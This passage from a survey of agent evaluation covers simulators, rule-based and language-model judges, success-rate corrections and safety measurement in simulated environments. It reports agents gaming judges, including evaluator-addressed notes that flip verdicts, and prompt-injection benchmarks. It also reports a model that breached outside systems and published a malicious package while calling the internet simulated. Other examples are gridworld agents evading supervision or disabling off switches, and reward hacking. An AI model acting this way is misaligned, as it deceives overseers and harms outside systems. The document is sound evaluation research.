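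An error in a rule-based program is easy to fix because it recurs in every run. One comparison with the sandbox is enough to find it, and correcting one line removes it from all later runs. A language model that writes each reply may get the same number right in one run and wrong in the next, and it has no line of code that testers can correct to fix the error.

Better predictions did not clearly lead to better play. Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons in which the same planner used two sources of predictions that differed in accuracy. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16, a worse one in 12 and a tie in 28. They say one reason is that the generated programs are deterministic, while enemies in some games move or reappear at random, so a move that looks safe in the program can be fatal in the game.

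### Adding chance to the code

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by using generated code for whatever follows fixed rules, such as paying for an oven, and a probabilistic model for whatever depends on chance, such as how many customers come in. On the file server, code would handle the deletions and the probabilistic model would account for the one network transfer in ten that times out.

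The method also corrects the code step by step. The program predicts each recorded transition, and the method sorts any error into one of four kinds: the code crashes, rejects an action that the environment allowed, allows one that the environment rejected, or predicts the wrong result. A language model then proposes several edits, each of which adds, removes or replaces one function. The method keeps the edit that best corrects the prediction, but only if it also improves predictions for a separate set of transitions. Without that condition, the method could correct the `tmp` error by adding a rule that deleting `tmp` frees 22 GB, which would be wrong as soon as the stalled program closes its file.

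The method learns how the uncertain quantities depend on one another. In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that customer satisfaction affects the number of customers on the same day, which the written description didn't state. It also added a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. An agent that planned with this model finished 50 days with an average budget of 9,951. With a model that predicted each quantity independently, the average was 4,853 and the results varied far more from run to run. With a model that linked the quantities in a random chain, the average was 988. An unreliable network may have similar dependencies, since a second transfer is more likely to time out just after the first one has. A simulator that treats the two transfers as independent will overestimate how well an immediate retry works.

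### What hand-written rules leave out

People who write a simulator by hand, like a language model that writes one, can include only what they foresee. Suppose the author of a file-server simulator implements the usual commands for listing, moving and deleting files but forgets `find`, which can search for files and delete every match. An agent that runs `find` in the simulator gets the reply "command not found". On the live server, the same command might have deleted thousands of files. The test records a harmless mistake, so the agent passes despite its dangerous habit.

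Running the real operating system in a sandbox avoids this gap because the system comes with its own commands, but testers can still forget to install other programs, such as payroll software.

A language model has no fixed list of supported commands, so it will respond to commands nobody implemented, such as `find`. It may also produce events that no programmer thought of, such as a failed payroll job, so safety testers sometimes use language models to emulate tools. But the model gives no error message when it lacks the information to simulate a call correctly, and a made-up reply looks the same as a correct one.

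A simulator can combine a rule-based program with a language model. The program keeps the state and answers every call it implements, and the language model answers the rest. The test log should record which one produced each reply. If 90 of 100 runs never needed the language model, testers can report those 90 separately and repeat the other 10 once the program supports the missing commands. Runs that needed the language model are likely to involve unusual commands, so leaving them out would make the agent look more predictable than it is.

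## Judging plans and outcomes with a language model or a rule-based checker

Like the simulator, the evaluation oracle that judges a plan or a finished run can be a program or a language model. On the file server, it could be the script that checks the disk or a language model that reads the transcript.

Language models and rule-based checkers can both accept failures and reject successes, and several standard measures distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of accepted plans or runs that are good. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of good ones that the judge accepts. The false positive rate is the share of bad ones that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, which makes its false positive rate zero, though it may still reject some valid plans.

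### Checking a plan before anyone runs it

VAL is a sound checker for plans written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL description lists what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what the action changes. Starting from the initial state, VAL checks each action's preconditions and updates the state, then compares the final state with the goal. If the description of the file server forbids deleting a folder that a link points to, VAL rejects the three-folder plan when it reaches `backup-old`.

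Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, used VAL to grade GPT-4 as a judge. The test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 proposed a plan for each of 100 problems, judged it, and tried again after a rejection, up to 15 times. These are its verdicts on the 100 final plans:

| | Valid according to VAL | Invalid according to VAL | Total |
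|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 | 92 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 | 8 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans (98 per cent recall) and 38 of the 45 invalid ones (an 84 per cent false positive rate). Of the 92 plans it accepted, 54 were valid (59 per cent precision).

A false positive rate that high makes a judge nearly useless when valid plans are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are valid. A judge with these error rates accepts 98 of the valid plans and 760 of the invalid ones. About 11 per cent of the accepted plans are then valid, compared with 10 per cent of all the proposed plans.

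However, the 84 per cent false positive rate probably exaggerates how lenient GPT-4 was. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the final plans include every invalid plan it accepted but hardly any of the invalid ones it rejected. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in total. If nearly all the rejected plans were invalid, the rate over all 348 was about 13 per cent.

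*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports GPT-4's verdicts on 500 Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 accepted 131 of 155 valid plans (85 per cent) and 64 of 345 invalid ones (19 per cent). If 10 per cent of proposed plans were valid, a judge with these acceptance rates would raise that share to about 34 per cent among the plans it accepted, so about two-thirds of them would still fail.

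The follow-up also compared GPT-4 with sound programs as judges in four puzzles. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved. In the last column, GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

| Puzzle | Single attempt | GPT-4 judges and gives feedback | Program judges and reports the first error | Program judges, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
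| Making 24 from four numbers | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Colouring a graph | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique raised the score in ordinary Blocksworld and lowered it in the other three puzzles, while a sound checking program raised it in all four. In graph colouring and the renamed Blocksworld, GPT-4 was too strict. It rejected more than 95 per cent of correct answers and then replaced them with worse ones. The last column suggests that much of the benefit came from the program's reliable verdict rather than its explanations, although the explanations helped in ordinary Blocksworld.

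### How far the old result still holds

Later models did much better, partly because researchers gave them a better way to check plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, imitate VAL by looking up each action's preconditions, checking them and writing out the next state. This self-critique raised the share of Blocksworld problems solved from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent, or to 89.3 per cent when each plan was judged by a vote over five separate checks. With VAL as the judge, the share was 91.5 per cent.

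Most of the improvement depended on the instructions. In a version with up to seven blocks, self-critique raised the score from 56 to 80 per cent with the full instructions, which included the puzzle's rules and a checking procedure. When the prompt asked only for a careful step-by-step evaluation, the score rose by just over one percentage point. Some of GPT-4's errors in 2023 may therefore have come from its prompt, which described the puzzle but apparently did not specify how to check a plan.

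Accepting invalid plans was still the most common error. In the main test with up to seven blocks, Gemini solved 79.5 per cent of problems when it judged its own plans and 92.7 per cent when VAL judged them.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on eight kinds of planning question, including whether a given plan reaches its goal. Plan checking was among the skills that improved with model size and with longer reasoning. The models improved much less at judging whether a state is reachable at all, probably because ruling out a state requires considering every possible path, while checking a plan requires following only one.

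How well language models write plans also hints at how well they can judge them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. A model that can write valid plans for such tasks must keep track of preconditions well. But *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four other models failed to reach the goal in most cases, even with plans of 2 to 30 actions, and that their most common error was ignoring a precondition. Results depended mainly on the underlying model.

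None of these studies measured how often a current frontier model accepts an invalid plan, and the error rates from 2023 are a poor guide. The case for a sound checker doesn't depend on those rates. Where a formal description exists, VAL can check a plan with little compute and never accepts one that violates the description. A language model's verdict is mainly useful where nobody has written a description.

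### What a sound checker can miss

Like any specification, a PDDL description covers only what its writers thought of, and a language model that writes one can add errors. If the description is wrong, even a sound checker will enforce the wrong rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which most PDDL written by language models was grammatically correct, but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning.

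Running a plan and watching for error messages is an even weaker check. *SIMMER* (2026) tested plans written by six models for 100 cooking tasks. Depending on the model, 29 to 52 per cent of the plans contained a fault that raised no error during execution but made the result wrong or unsafe.

### Judging what an agent did

Finished runs are harder to judge than formal plans, because people word tasks loosely and an agent can complete them in many ways. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks. Experts labelled each run for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition, and the researchers compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with these labels.

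No language-model judge reached 70 per cent precision, so more than 30 per cent of the runs each one marked as successful had failed. The best judge had 69.8 per cent precision and 83.1 per cent recall. The benchmarks' official rules had a higher precision of 83.8 per cent, but identified only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs.

One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule-based checker accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it marked the run as a failure.

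The judges tended to accept the agent's claims. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but didn't complete the purchase, yet the judge wrote that it had. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote in its reasoning that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the mistake.

These errors affected some agents much more than others. The table shows success rates in per cent on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

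| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The language-model judge overstated every agent's success rate by 5 to 19 points, and the rule-based checker understated it by 4 to 24 points. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts found that GPT-4o had succeeded more often, so agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that a ranking is right.

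### Judges from 2026

Newer judges make the opposite mistake on some of the same data, rejecting many successful runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (with and without reasoning) as judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs. Precision was between 77 and 89 per cent, but recall was only 35 to 65 per cent. Both measures are closer to those of the official rules of 2025 than to those of that year's language-model judges.

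The judges may have missed some successes because they had no screenshots and because Subramanian shortened both the agent's reasoning and the text of the final page. Each judge gave a probability of success, and Subramanian counted anything from 50 per cent up as a success. A lower cut-off would have raised recall but somewhat reduced precision. The judges look better on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. Opus gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

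All the judges were weak at detecting side effects. Their F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high, were between 27 and 34 per cent. These figures are rough because only 19 of the runs had side effects, but detecting side effects matters most for catching the deletion of a folder that someone needs.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared judges on 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents. They combined six judging methods with five language models, and accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 per cent. With every language model, a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots from across the run matched or nearly matched more elaborate ones. Across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agents' success rates according to the most accurate judge had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those according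 to the human labels.

Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, and found that two of the language models behind the judges erred in opposite directions. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such runs were successes that the judges had rejected, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had accepted. In many of these, the agent had ignored a condition such as "nearest" or had done only part of the task. Changing the language model behind a judge can therefore turn an underestimate of the agent's success rate into an overestimate, even if the instructions stay the same.

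### Judging how the agent got there

A script that checks only the final state of the disk can miss what an agent did earlier. An agent might copy payroll records to a public folder, then delete the copy and leave the disk exactly as the script expects. The check also gives a score of zero both to an agent that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last.

*OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. For every step of a run, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A language model then tried to reproduce these labels from the whole run. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", on a scale of 0 to 100.

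| Question about each step | Second human annotator | Best version of GPT-5.6 overall |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed work but much worse at recognising impossible tasks. People marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3 per cent of cases. The model did so in 5.1 per cent of cases with the most reasoning and 9.7 per cent with no reasoning. If a judge labels an impossible task as possible, it will attribute the failure to the agent.

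Judging the process takes more work than checking the final state. Annotation required more than 5,000 hours, and only OpenAI's models could accept the hundreds of screenshots in a single request, so this comparison covers one family of judges. But judging the process reveals behaviour that a final check misses. For example, Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on unrelated actions.

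### Faults in rule-based checkers

Rule-based checkers can be wrong, though their consistency makes their verdicts easy to mistake for the truth. In AgentRewardBench, experts judged that about one in six of the runs passed by the official rules had failed. On AssistantBench, whose tasks involve searching the open web, the share was three in four.

Small details of the code can cause such errors. The grader for *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) at first looked for the correct value anywhere in an answer. A revised version required the value to match whole words but still passed answers that began with "UNKNOWN" and mentioned the value afterwards, so an agent could decline to answer and still get credit. After correcting the rules, the researchers regraded all the stored answers, and their main results held.

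Testers can find out whether a checker's rules are too lenient by running scripted agents that should fail. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks from India, uses agents that leave the answer empty, always refuse, or always give the most common answer. On 50 payment tasks, these agents solved 0, 0 and 2 tasks respectively. But on a public set of tax tasks, an agent that read everything and then made two deliberate mistakes still scored 80 per cent, so a high score on that set is weak evidence that an agent is careful.

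Audits of failed runs show that checkers also fail runs that succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 57 runs that the checkers of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had marked as failed. In eight of them the agent had succeeded, and in two the task was broken, such as reading the battery level on a machine without a battery. The same audit found that the checkers were right about all 24 failures it examined on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found that its own checks had wrongly failed 9 of 168 runs. Because these audits started from failed runs, they can't measure how many unsuccessful runs the checkers passed.

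Making a rule stricter can also make it reject correct answers. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested its grading rules on planted correct and wrong answers, and the strictest version accepted 16 of the 17 correct answers. It rejected the other because it reads only the first number in an answer. A similar test for the file-server script would include a run that deletes nothing, one that deletes everything, one that frees 39 GB, and one that frees the space in an unusual but harmless way.

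### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true success rate from the judged one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true success rate, q<sub>1</sub> the judge's sensitivity and q<sub>0</sub> its specificity. The judge accepts a share q<sub>1</sub> of the successes and a share 1 − q<sub>0</sub> of the failures, so the expected share of accepted runs is

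p = q<sub>1</sub>θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and accepts 25 per cent of an agent's runs. The true success rate is then (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.20/0.55, or about 36 per cent. Of every 100 runs, about 36 succeeded and 64 failed. The judge accepted about 22 of the successes and 3 of the failures.

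*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with this estimate, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. If testers measured those rates on 100 successes and 100 failures and the judge then assessed 1,000 new runs, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 27 to 46 per cent. The standard error would still be 4.1 points with an unlimited number of new runs.

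If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen runs of the new agent and used no judge, the standard error would have been only 3.4 points. The correction therefore saves work only if testers measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many agents.

But reusing the error rates means assuming that the judge has the same error rates for every agent, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. The WebArena results are evidence against this assumption. With GPT-4o as the judge, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher judged rate than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was the better agent. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both, the better agent would have had the higher judged rate, apart from chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It measured a judge's error rates on comparisons that involved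 AI-written reviews and also applied them to pairs of human reviews, which it describes as plausible but untested. Testers who can label some runs of every agent can avoid the assumption by using prediction-powered inference, as in the robot trials.

The formula also becomes unstable when the judge hardly distinguishes successes from failures, because the denominator is then close to zero. For GPT-4's verdicts on the 100 final Blocksworld plans, the denominator is 0.14, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 7 points in the estimate.

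A judge that looks for faults can also miss whole kinds of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored a system handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. Even if such a judge reports no faults, the true rate could be substantial. Only independent checks by people can reveal the faults it never detects, however many runs there are.

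### When the agent learns to satisfy the judge

The correction fails once developers train an agent on the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge from the example now accepts 50 per cent of the agent's runs, up from 25. The formula puts the true success rate at 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent, but the agent may not have improved at all. If it still succeeds 36 per cent of the time and has learned to make failures look like successes, the judge accepts 22 successes and 28 failures in every 100 runs. The estimate is then wrong because the formula still uses a specificity of 95 per cent, when the judge's specificity has dropped to 56 per cent.

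Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including failed runs, so wrongly accepted runs become more common. Picking the best of many runs by the judge's score has the same effect without training, just as a planner's search favors plans that its model overestimates. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether this happened, since it might also have risen because the agent improved or learned to report its successes more clearly. In this example, only a rate above 60 per cent would have revealed the error, because the formula would then give a success rate above 100 per cent.

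A language-model judge is especially vulnerable to manipulation because it reads text that the agent wrote. Subramanian took wrong answers from a question-answering test and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4 to 2.3 per cent of the correct verdicts from the four large judges, but 77 per cent of those from a small one. An agent in training could discover such notes by trial and error if they earned rewards.

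Training results from the mobile-agent study are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward and measured its best success rate on a set of easy tasks. The rate was 54.6 per cent with the rule-based checker and between 39.9 and 45.4 per cent with the three language-model judges. But the same rule-based checker also scored the final test, which gave the agent trained on it an advantage. If that agent learned to exploit a gap in the rules, the exploit would have counted as success in the test.

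Testers need fresh human labels on runs of the trained agent, and preferably a second judge that was not used in training. A sound plan checker is more robust because it rejects every invalid plan, however much the agent trains against it. But the agent can still learn to exploit whatever the formal description leaves out.

### Choosing and combining judges

Rules suit conditions that a program can read directly from the environment, such as free disk space, the existence of a file or the balance of an account. They are also better when a false pass would cause serious problems, provided someone has tested them on planted failures. Language models suit free-text answers, tasks with many acceptable solutions, and questions about conduct, such as whether the agent looked for symbolic links before it deleted anything.

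How to combine a rule-based checker with a language-model judge depends on whether missed successes or false passes are worse. In AgentRewardBench, the rules recognised 56 per cent of successes and the best judge recognised 83 per cent. If their misses were independent, accepting a run when either accepts it would raise recall to 93 per cent, but would also let through every false pass made by either. Requiring both to accept would remove the false passes that only one of them makes, but would lower recall to 46 per cent.

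A more selective approach uses language models and rules where each is reliable. *OmniStepBench* (2026) had a language-model judge that sometimes gave credit for empty outputs or missing files. Fixed rules now flag suspicious scores, and a judge from a different model family reviews the evidence and sets unsupported scores to zero. The rules only select cases for review, so a badly written rule can't fail a good run by itself.

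For the file server, the script could fail any run that frees less than 40 GB or removes a protected path, whatever the language model's verdict. The language model would then read the transcripts of the remaining runs, along with facts that the agent didn't have, such as which programs use which folders. It would look for needed files missing from the protected list and for false statements in the agent's final report. The administrator would review every run that the model rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, because otherwise nobody would notice mistakes that both the script and the model missed.

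## Measuring safety when the environment is simulated

A judge with a small error rate can compare two agents' success rates well enough, but serious harms may be rarer than the judge's mistakes. Suppose the file-server agent breaks payroll in 2 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches both but also wrongly reports harm in 1 per cent of the harmless runs. The judge reports harm in about 12 runs, of which about 10 were harmless.

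Because harmful deletions are rare in recordings of careful administrators, a learned model also has few examples of them to learn from. A sandbox may not show the harm at all if its builders left out the payroll program.

### Finding which part failed

When an agent that passed its tests goes on to do harm, the fault may lie in the specification, the prediction or the decision.

| Fault | Example on the file server | How testers recognise it |
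|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified the harm | `backup-old` isn't on the protected list, and nothing checks payroll | The safety check passes the run even when it sees the real outcome |
| The model predicted too little harm | The model leaves out the symbolic link and gives a 0.1 per cent chance of damage | The check fails the real outcome, but the forecast was low |
| The planner predicted the harm and ignored it | The model gives a 30 per cent chance of damage, but the objective deducts only 100 points for it | The forecast was high, and the planner chose the plan anyway |

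In the last case, deleting the folder earns 40 points and the expected penalty is 30, so the planner deletes it. A better world model would fix only the second fault. An oracle ablation, which replaces the learned model with the ground-truth environment, can show whether the learned model caused the failure.

Some prediction errors come from the type of model. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that object-tracking models can miss rare objects.

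### Limits on the average, the probability and the single run

Testers also have to say how much harm they will accept. Let C be the harm done in one run, measured here as the number of hours that payroll is down. Three common kinds of limit are:

- **Expected cost:** the average of C over many runs is at most 1 hour.
- **Probability:** C exceeds 8 hours in at most 1 per cent of runs.
- **Per run:** C never exceeds 8 hours.

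Suppose agent A does no harm in 199 of 200 runs and stops payroll for 100 hours in the other one. The average stoppage is 0.5 hours per run, and only 0.5 per cent of runs have a stoppage longer than 8 hours, so A meets the first two limits but breaks the third. Agent B delays payroll by 0.9 hours in every run and meets all three. A tester who ranks the agents by average harm will prefer A, although only A can make the company miss a payday.

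### What a clean test shows

If an agent does harm in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 300 runs, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so testers who see no harm in 300 real trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. One harmful run among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Agent A would complete 300 runs without an accident 22 per cent of the time.

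A million clean rollouts in a learned model bound the rate at about 3 in a million, but only in the model. The rate in the environment depends on how far the two differ. If the model's one-step probabilities are never off by more than d, in the total variation distance used for the simulation lemma, and a run has T steps, then

harm rate in the environment ≤ harm rate in the model + 1 − (1 − d)<sup>T</sup>

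With d = 0.01 and 30 commands, the second part of the bound is 26 per cent. The million rollouts have reduced the first part to almost nothing, so the whole bound is also about 26 per cent. This is a worst case, but more rollouts can't reduce the second part.

Correcting simulated trials with real ones also fails here. If 300 matched pairs contain no harm in either the model or the environment, every difference is zero, so the formula gives a harm rate and standard error of zero, although the real trials still support only the 1 per cent bound.

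Testers can learn more from the same number of real trials by choosing which situations to test. Suppose 2 per cent of ordinary runs involve a folder with a link pointing to it. A set of 300 ordinary runs then contains about six of these, and six runs without harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to 39 per cent for linked folders. If testers instead set up 300 runs with linked folders and see no harm, that rate is below 1 per cent. Harm from linked folders in ordinary use is then below about 0.02 per cent, provided that the 2 per cent figure is right and the constructed cases resemble natural ones. Model rollouts are useful for finding such situations, since testers can take any plan that does harm in the model and replay it in the sandbox.

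### Five levels of realism

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour by how realistic their environments are.

| Level | What responds to the agent | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Nothing, because the interaction is already over | 0 |
| Emulated | A language model that writes the tools' replies | 1 |
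| Sandboxed | Structured tools, often synthetic ones, in isolation | 34 |
| Containerised | Real software, such as a shell and a browser, in an isolated container | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

The file-server sandbox would count as containerised under this scheme. The scheme includes recorded logs because some related benchmarks test whether a model can recognise danger in a finished transcript.

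Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, the emulated benchmark, in 2023. GPT-4 emulated 311 tools across 144 test cases, so nobody had to install the tools. According to Li and colleagues, setting up and running a case this way took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9 per cent of cases.

People then checked the failures that ToolEmu had reported and confirmed 68.8 per cent as real risks. Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2 per cent the false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of safe runs that set off an alarm. If the same share of the safest agent's reported failures were false, its confirmed failure rate would be about 16 per cent. The check also does not cover harms that GPT-4 failed to simulate, and language models often get a tool's reply right but its effects wrong.

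### Whether realism raises the unsafe rate

Li and colleagues conclude that measured unsafe rates are higher in more realistic environments. Their main evidence is that the rate was 23.9 per cent in ToolEmu and 50 to 86 per cent in OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 356 tasks with a real shell, file system, browser and messaging program. In one kind of task, an agent trying to free disk space may delete critical system files.

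The two figures count different things. The 50 to 86 per cent covers only tasks in which the user means well and nobody else interferes, and it leaves out runs in which the agent got stuck before it reached the hazard. Between 35 and 49 per cent of runs ended that way, often because the agent couldn't log in or find its way around a website. The range over the seven models changes a great deal with the method of counting:

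| Runs counted | Judge | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, only runs that reached the hazard | Language model | 49–73% |
| All tasks, only runs that reached the hazard | Rules that check the final state | 32–52% |
| All tasks, all runs | Language model | about 30–41% |
| All tasks, all runs | Rules that check the final state | about 17–34% |

ToolEmu's figure falls inside the last range, but the lower ranges are probably too low. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, two experts labelled 72 per cent unsafe, while the language-model judge had labelled 36 per cent unsafe. The judge had misclassified many unsafe runs as stuck.

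More realistic environments don't always produce higher unsafe rates. Agent-SafetyBench has no real tools, yet the 16 agents tested on it behaved safely in only 30.4 per cent of cases on average. Realism can also lower the unsafe rate, because an agent that can't get past a real login page never reaches the confidential file behind it.

Li and colleagues' own experiments allow a closer comparison, since they ran the same twelve models on two benchmarks of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On InjecAgent, which they class as sandboxed, ten of the models never carried out the attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, which they class as containerised, the models did so in 40 to 100 per cent of cases. The direction of this difference agrees with their conclusion, but three models went from 0 to 100 per cent, and differences in the attacks or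 the scoring seem more likely than more realistic tools to have caused such a large increase. A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks twice and change only the system that responds to their commands.

The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks safest. Four benchmarks' safety rankings of twelve models agreed no better than chance (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest model on a test of whether agents break rules to reach a target, but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

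An agent may mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, although separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of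 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the model's reasoning correctly treated the systems or the people as fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the rates imply for real systems, and adds that its automated tester was actively trying to provoke harm.

### Harms that raise no error

A simulator can detect a harm only if it tracks what the harm depends on. The kitchen model in *SIMMER* does this for food safety. GPT-5.4 drafted its rules for 77 actions and 262 objects, and people corrected them. If an agent slices raw chicken on a board, the program marks the board as contaminated, along with any vegetables that touch it afterwards. Every step still succeeds, and the program checks for contaminated food on the plate or a stove left on only after the plan has finished.

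The table shows the average number of failures per plan for GPT-5.4. Immediate failures break the rules for an action, such as picking up an egg with full hands. Latent failures let the plan continue. The ReAct and Inner Monologue methods give the agent feedback after each step.

| Method | Immediate failures | Latent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in one go | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 |
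| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 |
| Instructions to track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Instructions to check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both sets of instructions | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Feedback removed nearly all the immediate failures but increased the latent ones. According to the paper, latent failures rose because the feedback contains no sign of contamination, and the extra steps needed to correct other mistakes create more chances to spread it. A tester who counted only error messages would wrongly conclude that ReAct had nearly solved the problem.

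The safety improvement in the last row may not come from the instructions alone, because GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort there and low effort in the first row. The instructions also mention some of the hazards that the program checks for, including a cutting board used for both raw meat and vegetables. The result is good evidence that a model can avoid harms described to it, but weaker evidence that it can avoid others.

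### Scores that the agent doesn't see

Another way to detect unnoticed harm is to keep a second score. AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of small grid games in which the agent receives a reward and the evaluator also sees a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one game, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. Taking two more steps to push it aside earns 43 on both. In another game, crossing a forbidden square while the supervisor is away earns a reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17. The safe route earns 41 on both.

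The hidden score also fails to measure some unsafe behavior. In a third game, the agent can press a button that disables its off switch, but the two scores are always equal, so an evaluator has to check whether the agent pressed the button.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested whether language models could learn a hidden objective from very little information. In each round, the model played three episodes under a written set of rules. It then saw its actions, its rewards and an unexplained warning for each dangerous step, and rewrote the rules. After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of five games. In one game, it had worked out that entering a box's square from the north was dangerous but entering from the west was safe.

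Without the warnings, reflecting on reward made some behaviour worse. In a racing game, Claude first drove the right way round the track, with a hidden score of 20. In one run, the hidden score fell to 0 after one round of reflection and to −10 after two. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward fell too, from 10 to −5, so the agent was also failing at the objective it could see.

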